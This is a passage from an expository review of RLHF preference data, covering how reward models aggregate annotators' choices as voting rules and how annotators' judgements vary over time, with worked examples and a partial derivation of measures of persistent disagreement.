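Siththaranjan and colleagues give a sufficient condition for the fit to rank responses by average utility. They treat each judgement's utility for a response as the response's average utility plus a deviation. The condition is that the deviations are independent across responses and follow the same distribution, and that even a tiny advantage in average utility raises the chance of winning a comparison above one half. A response with a higher average then has a better chance against every rival, so its Borda score is also higher. Normally distributed errors satisfy the condition, which therefore covers an annotator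 who misjudges each response a little, in a random direction.

Careless answers also leave the order of the scores unchanged. If annotators answer 10% of comparisons at random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, every Borda score s becomes 0.9s + 0.05, which only moves the scores closer together.

The condition fails in the cases that matter most here. In the college example, opinions about the Pell Grant vary far more than opinions about ordinary advice, so the deviations don't follow the same distribution. In Alice's case, the deviations aren't independent, because being tired makes her value the stew less and the burger more.

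Sometimes the data rule out the noise model. In the A, B, C example, A beats B 60% of the time, so under that model A must have the higher average utility and should beat C at least as often as B does. But B beats C every time, and A beats C only 60% of the time. Independent, identically distributed errors around one shared utility can't produce this pattern, however large they are. The pattern doesn't show that the annotators have different values, since Alice alone produced the same numbers.

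### Different judges for different pairs

The theorem assumes that the same mix of annotators judges every pair, but this rarely happens in real projects. For example, OpenAI collected single labels, and Meta collected labels in weekly batches.

Suppose three equal batches of annotators each compare one pair of responses. In the first batch, 70% prefer A to B, in the second, 70% prefer B to C, and in the third, 70% prefer C to A. Each response wins 70% of one set of comparisons and 30% of another, so all three have the same total number of wins. The loss is lowest when their scores are equal, so the reward model predicts 50% for every pair. It represents the annotators as indifferent, although each batch had a clear preference. Its average loss is 0.693, the same as for a coin toss, while predicting 70% for each batch's preferred response would give 0.611.

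The three percentages add up to 210%, which is more than a fixed population of people with consistent rankings could produce. Each person could agree with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so the total could be at most 200%. Either the mixture of rankings changed between batches, or some people's own preferences were circular. The mixture could have changed even with the same annotators, if their preferences shifted between the weeks in which they judged the three pairs.

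A slightly weaker cycle can arise without any change. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the classic example, which goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in the 18th century. One-third of people rank A, B, C, one-third rank B, C, A, and one-third rank C, A, B. Each person's ranking is consistent, but two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. The fitted scores are again equal.

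Such cycles may be common in large sets. According to Xiao and colleagues, Liu and colleagues proved that with only three annotators, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a companion result for a growing number of annotators and calls reward-based alignment statistically fragile under general preferences. But these results cover cycles anywhere in the set, and a cycle among poor responses would matter little for a policy that mostly learns to produce the best ones.

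The number of comparisons per pair also matters. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) criticises RLHF because its solution depends on which comparisons are in the dataset. In the earlier example, where 60% rank the options A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, B wins if annotators compare all pairs equally often. If they compare A with B twice as often as they compare either with C, A and B get the same score. If they compare A with B more often than that, A wins. A developer who collects extra labels on the closest contest could change its result without changing anyone's opinion.

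### Majority votes as labels

Some developers collect several judgements per pair of responses and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues note that this common practice discards the size of the majority as noise. Keeping only the majority's choice also changes the voting rule that the fitted score follows. Xiao and colleagues show that a Bradley–Terry fit to majority labels follows the Copeland rule, which ranks each response by how many other responses it beats in a majority vote.

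In the A, B, C example, A beats both other responses, B beats one and C beats none, so the Copeland rule ranks A first. A response that a majority prefers to every other response is called a Condorcet winner, and the rule always ranks it first if there is one.

The drawback is that a majority of 51% now counts the same as one of 99%. The rankings of the 40% who put A last disappear from the data, as would every judgement Alice made when she was tired. Since no label contradicts the order A, B, C, the loss keeps falling as the scores move apart, so their final spacing depends on a penalty or on when the developer stops training rather than on the size of the majority.

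Xiao and colleagues argue that ordinary RLHF often behaves this way already. If each pair has a single annotator, every recorded preference is 0% or 100%, and the fit will find the Condorcet winner among those preferences if one exists. They suggest this explains why RLHF works well in practice despite its theoretical faults.

The argument has a gap, because the winner among the recorded labels may not be the winner in the population. If we draw one judgement at random for each pair in the A, B, C example, A wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, and B wins both of its comparisons with probability 0.4 × 1, or 40%. In the remaining 24% of cases, the labels form a cycle. Single labels therefore make B the recorded winner more often than A, even though a majority prefers A to each of the others. A reward model that generalises across thousands of similar prompts effectively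 averages over their single labels, which again gives the mixture and the Borda ranking.

A developer could also choose the rule deliberately. An and colleagues designed loss functions that approximate the Copeland and Kemeny rules, and tested them on synthetic data. The Kemeny rule picks the ranking that disagrees with the fewest individual judgements. Both rules would put A first in the example. None of these losses can distinguish minority judgements made by other people from those made by the same people on other days.

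### How a unanimous preference can lose

The discussion so far has assumed that each response's score can be set independently. A real reward model computes scores from features of the text, so changing the score of one response also changes the scores of others. This lets the model score responses that nobody has judged, but it can also break the most basic guarantee of a voting rule, that if everybody prefers one response to another, the first ranks higher. The Borda rule gives this guarantee when scores can be set independently.

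Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that the guarantee can fail when the score is a weighted sum of features. Their proof uses six responses, but four are enough to see the problem:

| Response | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.01 | 0.005 |

Suppose 60% of people value feature 1 with weight 1 and feature 2 with weight 4. They rank the responses A, B, D, C from best to worst. The other 40% dislike feature 1 (weight −1) and don't care about feature 2, so they rank the responses D, C, B, A. Everybody prefers D to C.

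Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all six comparisons gives a single pair of weights, about 0.2 for feature 1 and 0.1 for feature 2. With these weights, D's score is slightly negative and C's is zero, so the reward model ranks C above D even though every person prefers D.

This happens because C and D are almost identical. Ordering them correctly with any confidence would require large changes in the weights, which would make the predictions for A and B worse. The fit is therefore less accurate on the unanimous pair and more accurate on the pairs with large differences. Unlimited data wouldn't help, because the restriction is on the scores the model can assign.

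Ge and colleagues proved that fitting a linear reward model with any of a broad family of losses, including the logistic loss, can produce a ranking that contradicts a unanimous preference among annotators. Using majority labels doesn't prevent this, since they showed that every linear rule that depends only on majorities can also violate unanimity. They designed a rule that ranks responses as closely as possible to the Copeland order without reversing any unanimous preference.

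A weighted sum describes a reward model whose language model stays frozen while training adjusts only the last layer. In practice, developers often train the whole network, which lets the scores vary in more ways. According to Halpern and colleagues, Hollender and Kraiczy showed that the failure also occurs with richer kinds of scoring function. Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical, and the difference in the example is so small that few users would notice it. Still, *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports an algorithm that violates unanimity and majority preference less often than a linear Bradley–Terry model does, on both synthetic and real preference data.

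The result also applies when the voters are principles, such as helpfulness and low toxicity, instead of people. Hollender and Kraiczy study this setting, where each vote records which of two responses is better by one principle. A violation here means that a reward model can score a response above another that is better by every principle.

### What the pretrained model contributes

Developers have a limited number of comparisons, and where those comparisons provide little information, the score has to depend on something else. A reward model's features come largely from the language model it started as. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a reward model's value biases come from that starting model.

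Researchers examined ten leading open reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma. They asked 54 variants of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary as an answer. They used word lists from psychology to compare two families of values, agency, which covers individual goals (with words such as "success" and "skills"), and communion, which covers relationships (with words such as "love" and "friends").

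Models built on Llama ranked agency words higher, and communion words lower, than models built on Gemma did. On average, the ten top-scoring answers in the Gemma group included five communion words and no agency words, while those in the Llama group included 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. In earlier work, some of the same researchers compared two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the one built on Llama gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom".

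Existing models may differ in other ways, so the team also trained its own reward models from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using the same comparisons and training settings for both. The gap between them was widest at the beginning, narrowed during roughly the first third of training on 77,000 comparisons, and then persisted. Runs with different amounts of data suggested that about 100,000 comparisons or more were needed to bring the two close together. The original language models showed the same difference before any reward training, which supports the view that the reward models inherited it.

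Even 100,000 comparisons didn't close the gap between reward models built on Qwen, a family of models from Alibaba, and the others. The Qwen-based models leaned towards communion even more than those built on Gemma. A wide gap also remained between two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because their method deliberately preserved parts of the original language model.

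The answers in these experiments were mostly single words, and the team's own models were small. Preference datasets may also contain few comparisons that bear on whether love is greater than freedom, so the effect could be weaker on questions that annotators judged often. The results don't measure what percentage of the score comes from pretraining. They do establish that two developers could use the same annotators on the same days and get reward models with different values. Of the two public datasets that identify their annotators, PRISM is well below the size at which the Llama and Gemma models converged, and Community Alignment is above it.

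## How far one person's answers change over time

Alice's switch from the stew to the burger is hypothetical. Researchers measure how often real people change their answers by asking the same person the same question again. Test–retest agreement is the share of repeated questions on which the two answers match.

Researchers rarely measure how much one person's answers change over time. For *Consistency is Key* (2023), Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues searched more than 80,000 publications on language processing and found only 56 that reported how well annotators agreed with themselves. Most of these either repeated the questions within a single session, when annotators may remember their first answers, or gave too little information to work out the time between the two rounds.

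Even a fairly clear preference can produce unimpressive agreement between one person's answers. Suppose an annotator choosing between A and B picks A with probability p each time, regardless of their earlier answers. Two of their answers then match with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is 50% for someone who picks A half the time, 68% for someone who picks it 80% of the time, and 82% for someone who picks it 90% of the time.

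### Within a session

The best record of whole sessions comes from image labelling, where every question has a right answer. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) analysed a public dataset in which 2,571 crowd workers each sorted 200 pictures into ten categories, such as cats and trucks. It compared each worker's accuracy on the first 100 pictures with their accuracy on the last 100. Eighteen workers lost more than 10 percentage points, and nine of those had passed the dataset's attention checks. One worker was nearly perfect for about 120 pictures and then got much worse. Another fell to about 15% accuracy halfway through and then recovered. Other people labelled the same pictures accurately, so harder pictures don't explain the drops.

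Eighteen people are 0.7% of the workforce, which suggests that severe lapses are rare in a short and easy task. Fatigue seems to matter more in demanding work. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose success at recognising healthy mammograms fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. In another study they cite, trainee radiologists' draft reports became less similar to the final versions over the working day. The similarity partly recovered around lunch, but this recovery was smaller towards the end of the week.

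These studies could detect fatigue because they had correct answers or a supervisor's report for comparison. Preference data has no correct answers to check against, so a tired annotator's choice looks the same as any other.

Tiredness or distress might also change what a person wants from a response. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that annotators under sustained strain come to prefer responses that immediately comfort and validate the user. The strain could come from distressing prompts in the comparisons or carry over from other work, since the same vendors may assign people to label violent or abusive material.

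In one illustration, annotators make 20% of their judgements under strain, which makes them 15 percentage points more likely to pick the comforting response. If the two responses would otherwise be chosen equally often, the comforting one is chosen 53% of the time and its score rises by 0.12 relative to the other. Shared working conditions also reduce how much a developer can learn from a large workforce. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and judgements within each group have a correlation of 0.1, the data provide only as much information as 48 independent annotators would.

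All these numbers are invented. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators, and nobody has shown that strain changes the choices of people who compare chatbot responses. A developer with timestamps and annotator identifiers could check whether it does. If so, choices should drift during sessions, and people working under the same conditions should drift together. The hypothesis would lose support if choices stayed stable after allowing for changes in topics, models and instructions.

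### Over days

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Each description gave eight facts, including the years of life the transplant would add and the patient's time on the waiting list, number of dependent children, drinking habits and past violent crimes. People judged 60 pairs per session, for up to five sessions over up to two weeks. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the facts and the patients reordered so that people wouldn't recognise them.

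The study began with 1,410 people. The results cover the 404 who passed every attention check and completed at least three sessions; 132 of them completed all five. An earlier project, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), used the same kind of kidney decision with fewer than 50 participants per study.

For each repeated pair, Keswani and colleagues identified the patient each person chose most often, then counted how often that person chose the other one. The average was between 6% and 20%, depending on the pair. People were most consistent on two easy pairs, in which seven of the eight facts favored the same patient, and less consistent when the facts were more evenly divided.

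The figures seem low partly because they measure how often a person departs from their own most frequent answer. If a person gives their less usual answer 20% of the time, two of their answers match about 68% of the time. Someone who tossed a coin at all six showings of a pair would depart from their most frequent answer only 34% of the time on average, because whichever patient came up more often would count as the usual choice.

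People switched more often on pairs they found difficult and when their choices drew on more of the facts. Switching was also modestly linked to taking longer to decide. The researchers conclude that the changes are more than random noise. But the standard noise model, Bradley–Terry, also predicts the link with difficulty. In that model, an annotator whose scores never change picks the lower-scoring option 27% of the time when the scores are 1 point apart and 5% when they are 3 points apart.

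The evidence is better that people changed how they weighed the facts. For each person and session, the researchers fitted a simple model that predicted the person's choices from the eight facts. They then ran each person's models from two sessions on the same 10,000 random pairs and measured how much the predictions agreed, after correcting for chance. Agreement fell as the time between sessions grew, with a rank correlation of −0.12. A model based on 60 answers is rough, so two sessions would give somewhat different models even for someone who never changed. But there is no obvious reason for that error to grow with the time between sessions, so the trend suggests that people's priorities were changing, though the effect is small.

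Participants differed greatly from one another, which the averages don't show. The researchers split them at the median on both measures, stability of answers and stability of models. Of the participants, 147 were stable on both, 153 were unstable on both, and 104 were stable on only one. People with stable answers tended to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on. Those who were unstable on both kept using many facts, and the weights they gave those facts changed the most.

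This instability made people harder to predict. A neural Bradley–Terry model trained separately for each person had an error rate 16 points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one. The gap was only 5 points for a language model trained on everyone's answers together, but that model made more errors for every group. For the least stable people, individual models trained on the first, third or fourth session also made more mistakes the further ahead they had to predict, so a reward model of one of these people would start to go out of date within days. The same trend for the second session narrowly missed statistical significance.

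Laypeople making hypothetical decisions about transplants are a long way from annotators judging a chatbot. The closest retest comes from October 2026. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), researchers showed people two responses to a question they had once asked ChatGPT, one written with access to personal details about them and one without. Ten people came back three days later and judged the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices:

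| First answer | Same response preferred after three days |
|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 (73.9%) |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 (58.6%) |
| Both together | 51 of 75 (68.0%) |

The researchers had chosen pairs with substantial differences, so near-identical responses can't explain the switches. Some switches may have been to "about the same", which also counts as a change here. There were only 75 comparisons. Even if all of them were independent, the overall figure would have a margin of error of about 11 points, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance.

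Small shifts in opinion can look larger in comparisons than on a rating scale. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then rated them again after a substantial delay. They gave the same overall rating in 16 of 24 cases, and the average change was a third of a point. A change that small can reverse a person's choice between two responses they like almost equally.

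### Over weeks

Abercrombie and colleagues asked 16 crowd workers in the US to repeat four kinds of labelling after two weeks, with 50 items of each kind:

| Task | Two people agree | Same person agrees after two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Is it positive, negative or objective? | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Does a word refer to something? | 76.2% | 80.5% |
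| All tasks | 66.7% | 74.2% |

Asking the same person again produced only 7.5 percentage points more agreement than asking somebody else. Individual workers' average agreement with their own earlier answers ranged from 67.5% to 81.5%, so a few careless people can't account for the result. The figures probably exaggerate the instability of ordinary data, because the researchers chose items that earlier annotators had disagreed about. Still, they suggest that much of the disagreement between two annotators on such items might also have appeared if one person had answered twice.

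Some changes in a person's answers over weeks come from learning. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) had 25 people mark which of 20 persuasion techniques appeared in invented dialogues where someone tries to influence a teenager. The group included psychologists, communication experts, teachers, parents and adolescents. Each person labelled 30 dialogues in the first week, about 175 others over the next two weeks, and then the original 30 again from scratch.

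Annotators used nearly the same number of labels in both rounds, 1,821 and 1,816, but kept only about 65% of their original ones on average. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they agreed with their own earlier labels at 0.44 and with one another at about 0.32. Experts were more consistent than the others. Many changes looked like refinements, with annotators replacing the vague category "liking" with a more specific one. Annotators also worked faster and felt more certain in the second round.

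To test whether the later labels were better, the team taught language models the task with each set and compared the models' answers with labels from the middle weeks. The later labels gave slightly better results, with the overlap rising from 0.521 to 0.536 when 30 examples were used. This is weak evidence of greater skill, because the team had held a session to clarify the task after the first week. The later labels may match the middle ones only because everyone had received the same clarifications by then. The annotators also reported a heavier workload and rated their own performance lower at the end, so some of them may have been learning and tiring at the same time.

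### Over months and years

There is little evidence on longer periods, and none of the studies below had people repeat comparisons of chatbot responses. Abercrombie and colleagues found one study that compared intervals of a week, two weeks and a month. Annotators matched words between a text and its translation, and their consistency fell steadily as the interval grew.

*Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) reports the longest intervals between one person's repeated answers in recent work. An expert divided three Sumerian myths into episodes and gave each episode one of seven labels, such as "exchange" or "disruption", then repeated this until there were three readings of each myth, five weeks to ten months apart. Agreement above chance was 0.47 to 0.73 for where the episodes began, but only 0.17 to 0.29 for the labels. The expert had invented the labels, so unfamiliarity can't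 explain the low agreement. In two of the myths, the labels followed much the same sequence in each reading but tended to start one step earlier or later. The expert seems to have kept a similar overall interpretation, even though comparing the labels one by one makes the readings look almost unrelated.

*Long-term Measurements* (2026) argues that users' goals can shift over months as they age and their circumstances change, while most ways of training and evaluating language models assume fixed preferences. Public events might also change the views of a whole population at once, and Abercrombie and colleagues suggest #MeToo as an example. Annotators might agree with one another before and after such an event but disagree with their own earlier answers. The usual check compares different people at about the same time, so it would miss the change.

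Using AI may also change how people judge it. Participants in *Tailored to you* (2026) rated a chatbot as more competent and useful over successive sessions and felt closer to it. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found in experiments that one short conversation in which people shared their emotions with an AI made them more likely to choose an AI over a human next time. If annotators react in similar ways, giving feedback changes θ, and therefore the feedback they give next.

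### Four kinds of response

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people were asked the same political questions at different times, their answers on several issues were only weakly correlated. Many of them apparently had no opinion and answered anyway, perhaps to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues apply this idea to training data and distinguish four kinds of response. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no preference. A constructed preference is formed on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, so a change in wording or mood can change the answer. A measurement artefact comes from a problem with the task, such as a confusing scale or an annotator who didn't read the response. A genuine preference reflects what the person values, although it may not be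 fully settled.

They looked for these in the PRISM dataset and found 44 cases in which one person had rated an identical response to an identical prompt at least 15 points apart on the 100-point scale, and sorted them by kind:

| Kind | Cases | Example | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A standard friendly reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer on whether Kanye is a good role model | 87, 54 |
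| Measurement artefact | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeated the prompt | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 (2%) | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 |

These percentages don't apply to PRISM as a whole, because the researchers selected cases where the ratings had already changed a lot. They also sorted the cases largely by content. If a prompt seemed to give no reasonable basis for a preference, they classed the changed rating as a non-attitude, so it is unsurprising that every case involving generic content ended up in that category.

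Some of the people in the 25 cases may have had a reason to change their scores. PRISM participants saw responses side by side, so they might score a plain greeting high beside poor alternatives and low beside a warmer reply. Each participant also gave all their scores in a single task, so these changes are little evidence of how opinions develop over time.

Consistency is also a limited test of validity. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may always take "helpful" to mean informative while another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both would score high on a retest, even though they were answering different questions.

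### What filtering removes

The researchers also measured what happens when a developer removes inconsistent annotators. They used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of various prompts from 0 to 100. The prompts don't repeat, so the researchers compared each person's ratings of similar prompts. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. When the researchers judged two prompts equivalent, a person's ratings of them differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time.

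Annotators with below-median inconsistency rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the others. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that because more inconsistent annotators also tend to judge more permissively, their inconsistency doesn't average out like harmless noise.

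The direction of the effect matters, but it has more than one possible cause. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so strict raters may look more reliable partly because of the scale. Removing annotators at random would also reverse some close majorities, so instability may not account for the full 18.6%. The researchers say it is still unknown whether such filtering produces better reward models.

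Whatever the cause, filtering changes whose judgement the score represents. It gives some people zero weight in the mixture, and in this dataset those people were more lenient on average. A developer who filters for quality control would therefore also make the reward model stricter about harm.

### Can an unstable choice be a weak preference?

People who change their answers may still favor one option overall. If Alice picks the stew over the burger on 75% of occasions, she has a weak preference for the stew, and the Bradley–Terry model can represent it as a score gap of log 3, or about 1.1. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this point for constructed preferences and agree that training on such choices can be defensible. But they object that the model can't distinguish a weak preference from the absence of any preference, or from a choice that depends on something irrelevant, such as the order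 of the responses.

The retest of chatbot responses gives the reply some support. If people chose at random when they called a response "slightly better", they would agree with themselves about 50% of the time, or less if some switched to a tie. They agreed 58.6% of the time, as we would expect from someone who picks their favored response 71% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of about 0.9. For "much better", the same calculation gives 85% and a gap of 1.7. On these rough figures, a slight preference contains about half as much signal as a strong one. The researchers excluded slight preferences when they trained and tested their reward model, which made the data cleaner but lost this signal.

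The objection that annotators may have no preference is less serious for comparisons. If these annotators choose at random, their answers have the same effect as careless ones and, with enough data, leave the order of the scores unchanged. The greater risk is that they use a shortcut, such as always choosing the longer response. Their choices would then be very stable and would train the reward model to give longer responses higher scores. Researchers would not detect this with a retest unless they also varied the length of the responses.

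A single agreement figure can't settle which explanation is right in a particular dataset. Each of these annotators would agree with themselves 68% of the time:

- One leans 80/20 on every pair.
- One has a firm preference on 36% of pairs and tosses a coin on the other 64%.
- One always picks A when rested and B when tired, and is tired on 20% of occasions, independently each time.

The first annotator's choices are unstable because the preference is weak. The second has no preference on most pairs, and the third has a clear preference on every occasion. Asking about the same pair many times would separate the second annotator from the others, but separating the first from the third would also require knowing when the annotator was tired.

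Abercrombie and colleagues combined agreement between people with each person's agreement with their own earlier answers. They expected people to disagree with each other on subjective questions but keep their own answers the same, and on ambiguous questions to disagree both with each other and with their own earlier answers. Two researchers then labelled the questions as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. They often disagreed about the labels, and the labels they settled on didn't predict either kind of agreement.

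### Legitimate change and noise

A developer with a perfect record of how someone's preferences changed would still have to decide which changes to respect. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow legitimate changes, meaning those that come from something like reflection or new values. They think it should ignore changes due to fatigue, lapses of attention or other arbitrary factors.

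Their own results show how hard this distinction is to apply. Many participants based their decisions on fewer facts in later sessions. Their earlier answers are the better guide if they were tired and looking for a shortcut, but the later ones are better if they had worked out which facts mattered to them. The choices would look the same in both cases. It is also unclear why some participants kept changing how much weight they gave each fact. They may not have formed a view yet, or they may prefer to consider each patient afresh.

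The same applies to Alice. If she chose the burger because she had skipped lunch, her Sunday answer is probably the one to follow. If she chose it because her doctor had told her that morning that she no longer needed to avoid burgers, her Friday answer is. Keswani and colleagues therefore recommend collecting people's reasons along with their choices. That should help, but people don't always know their reasons. When Markiewicz and colleagues interviewed five of their annotators about labels they had changed, the annotators could not explain some of the changes they had noticed.

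## What comparison data can reveal about the source of disagreement

Suppose 100 annotators each compare responses A and B, and 50 choose each one. At least three very different populations could have produced this result:

| Population | Share choosing A | Same person gives two different answers | Would answer "no preference" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two firm camps of equal size | 50% | never | never |
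| Everyone wavers, and prefers A on half of all occasions | 50% | 50% of the time | never |
| Nobody has a preference, and everyone guesses | 50% | 50% of the time | always |

A developer should probably treat these populations differently. If people fall into two firm camps, that is a reason to give different people different answers. If everyone wavers, it makes more sense to average over many judgements. If nobody has a preference, the developer needs a better question. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) worked out which kinds of data can distinguish these cases.

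### Why forced choices reveal only the average direction

Their model covers one comparison at a time. Each annotator has a stable type, which includes anything lasting that affects the judgement, such as values, taste in style or a reading of the instructions. On any occasion the annotator prefers A, prefers B, or has no preference. The chance of having no preference is a. The person's lean, m, is the chance of preferring A minus the chance of preferring B. It runs from −1 for someone who always prefers B to 1 for someone who always prefers A.

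Three quantities then describe the population:

- μ, the average direction, is the mean of m across people.
- τ, the persistent disagreement, is the variance of m across people.
- α, the share without a preference, is the mean of a.

The chances of preferring A and B add up to 1 − a and differ by m, so the chance of preferring A is (1 − a + m)/2. Now suppose the form forces a choice, and people with no preference toss a fair coin. The chance that this person chooses A is

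(1 − a + m)/2 + a/2 = (1 + m)/2.

The a has cancelled out. Averaging over people gives

P(A chosen) = (1 + μ)/2.

If every label comes from a different, anonymous person, the labels are independent tosses of one coin with this bias. Unlimited data would reveal the bias exactly, and therefore μ, but nothing else. ∎

Saravanan and colleagues also proved that, for a given μ, α can be anything up to 1 − |μ|, and τ can be anything up to 1 − α − μ². If 60% of people choose A, μ is 0.2, so τ could be anywhere from 0 to 0.96, and α anywhere from 0 to 0.8. (At α = 0.8, a fifth of people always prefer A and everyone else guesses.) Any test that uses only these labels to tell apart two populations with the same μ will be wrong at least half the time for one of them, regardless of the network's size or the loss function.

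People with no preference may not choose as if flipping a fair coin. Suppose 30% of people prefer A, 30% prefer B, and 40% have no preference but choose A three-quarters of the time because it is longer. A again gets 60% of the choices, even though the real preferences are evenly split. If the developer doesn't know how people with no preference choose, even μ is uncertain.

### Asking the same person twice

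Repeated questions reveal τ. Take a person with lean m who answers twice, with no influence of one answer on the other. The chance that the answers differ is

2 × (1 + m)/2 × (1 − m)/2 = (1 − m²)/2.

The mean of m² across people is μ² + τ, by the definition of variance. The average chance that one person's two answers differ is therefore

D_same = (1 − μ² − τ)/2.

Two different people each choose A with probability (1 + μ)/2, independently, so they disagree with probability

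D_diff = (1 − μ²)/2.

Subtracting gives

D_diff − D_same = τ/2.

For example, if 60% prefer A, two people disagree 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time. If a person contradicts their own earlier answer 32% of the time, the gap is 16 percentage points and τ is 0.32. τ would reach its maximum of 0.96 only if nobody ever contradicted themselves, so a third of the disagreement between people is persistent.

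Different populations can produce the same result. In one, half the people choose A about 88% of the time and the other half about 32% of the time. In another, a third of people never change their answer, and 60% of that third always choose A, while everyone else chooses A 60% of the time. Both populations have μ = 0.2 and τ = 0.32. Only the second has firm preferences that a developer could use to personalise responses, and only for a third of its members.

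A large τ doesn't prove that people have different values either, since annotators who consistently read the instructions differently from one another also add to it.

Estimating τ for a single comparison takes more answers than most prompts get. In the example, 400 people answering twice and another 1,000 answering once would give an estimate accurate to within about 0.1. But the identity also holds for averages over many comparisons, so a developer could spread the repeats over a whole dataset and learn the average τ, though not which prompts it comes from. On the offensive-language questions that Abercrombie and colleagues repeated after two weeks, the gap was 6.1 percentage points. If we treat the answers as yes or no, the average τ was about 0.12 out of a possible 0.63, so most of the disagreement wasn't persistent by this measure.

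### Allowing "no preference"

A "no preference" button can distinguish people who guess from people who waver, which repeated comparisons can't do because both groups contradict themselves half the time. If people use the button honestly, the share who press it is α, and the share choosing A minus the share choosing B is μ. But the button doesn't help measure τ, since neither people in firm camps nor people who waver would press it. A developer needs both repeated comparisons and the button to learn all three quantities.

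Saravanan and colleagues checked this in simulations where the right decision was to average, personalise or ask for more information. Forced choices alone did little better than guessing. Repeats identified the cases for personalisation but missed those where many people had no preference, and the button did the reverse. Only repeats and the button together reliably identified all three kinds of case. The simulated annotators followed the model exactly, so the results confirm the mathematics but don't test how real people use the button.

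A single button for "no preference" may cover two different answers, since a person may find two responses equally good or may be unable to compare them because, say, one is kinder and the other more accurate. Separate buttons would show how common each answer is. Christiano and colleagues offered both, but they counted a tie as half a vote for each response. Ten ties then affect the fit the same way as five votes for each response, so the fitted model loses the distinction between ties and evenly split votes.

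*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) keeps ties as a separate outcome. Direct preference optimization trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, and the paper adapts it to use the Davidson model, which adds ties to Bradley–Terry. This uses more of the data, but the Davidson model gives every pair of equally scored responses the same chance of a tie. It therefore can't distinguish a pair that evenly divides people with strong preferences from one that leaves everyone indifferent.

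If annotators can answer "no preference" on both occasions, a developer can also learn whether the same people keep choosing it and whether their views tend to differ from everyone else's. If both are true, dropping their "no preference" answers would shift the mixture weights towards people with other views.

### When people change between answers

The identity assumes that each person's lean is the same on both occasions. Suppose instead that everyone is firm at any given moment, but some people change their minds. In January, 60% prefer A. By June, 16% of the population have moved from A to B for good, and another 16% from B to A. The overall split is still 60–40, so two randomly chosen people still disagree 48% of the time, while 32% of people give different answers in January and June.

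These are the same figures as before, so the formula again gives τ = 0.32. A developer would conclude that two-thirds of the disagreement was passing noise and might average it away. But nobody was ever unsure, and the true τ was 0.96 on both dates. Two answers from each person are not enough to distinguish lasting change from inconsistency.

In general, if a person's lean is m₁ on the first date and m₂ on the second, the gap between D_diff and D_same equals half the covariance of m₁ and m₂ across people. This covariance is large when the people who lean towards A more than others on the first date still do so on the second, and it equals τ if nobody's lean has changed.

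A short interval can cause the opposite error. If a developer asks Alice about dinner twice on the same Friday evening, she is hungry both times and picks the burger both times. Her hunger then counts as a persistent difference between her and other people. She may also remember her first answer and repeat it, which violates the assumption that the answers are independent.

The identity also fails when everyone's preferences change together, but the dates can fix this. Suppose everyone prefers A in January and B in June. People disagree with each other 0% of the time within each month, and with their own earlier answers 100% of the time. Putting these rates into the identity gives τ = −2, which is impossible for a variance. The developer should instead compare one person's January answer with another person's June answer. Those also disagree 100% of the time, which gives τ = 0. This is correct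 because people never differed from each other on the same date.

### What several intervals would add

With dated repeats at several intervals, a developer could see how long differences between people last. The figures in this table are invented:

| Time between answers | Two people disagree | One person's answers differ | Twice the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| An hour | 48% | 10% | 0.76 |
| A week | 48% | 20% | 0.56 |
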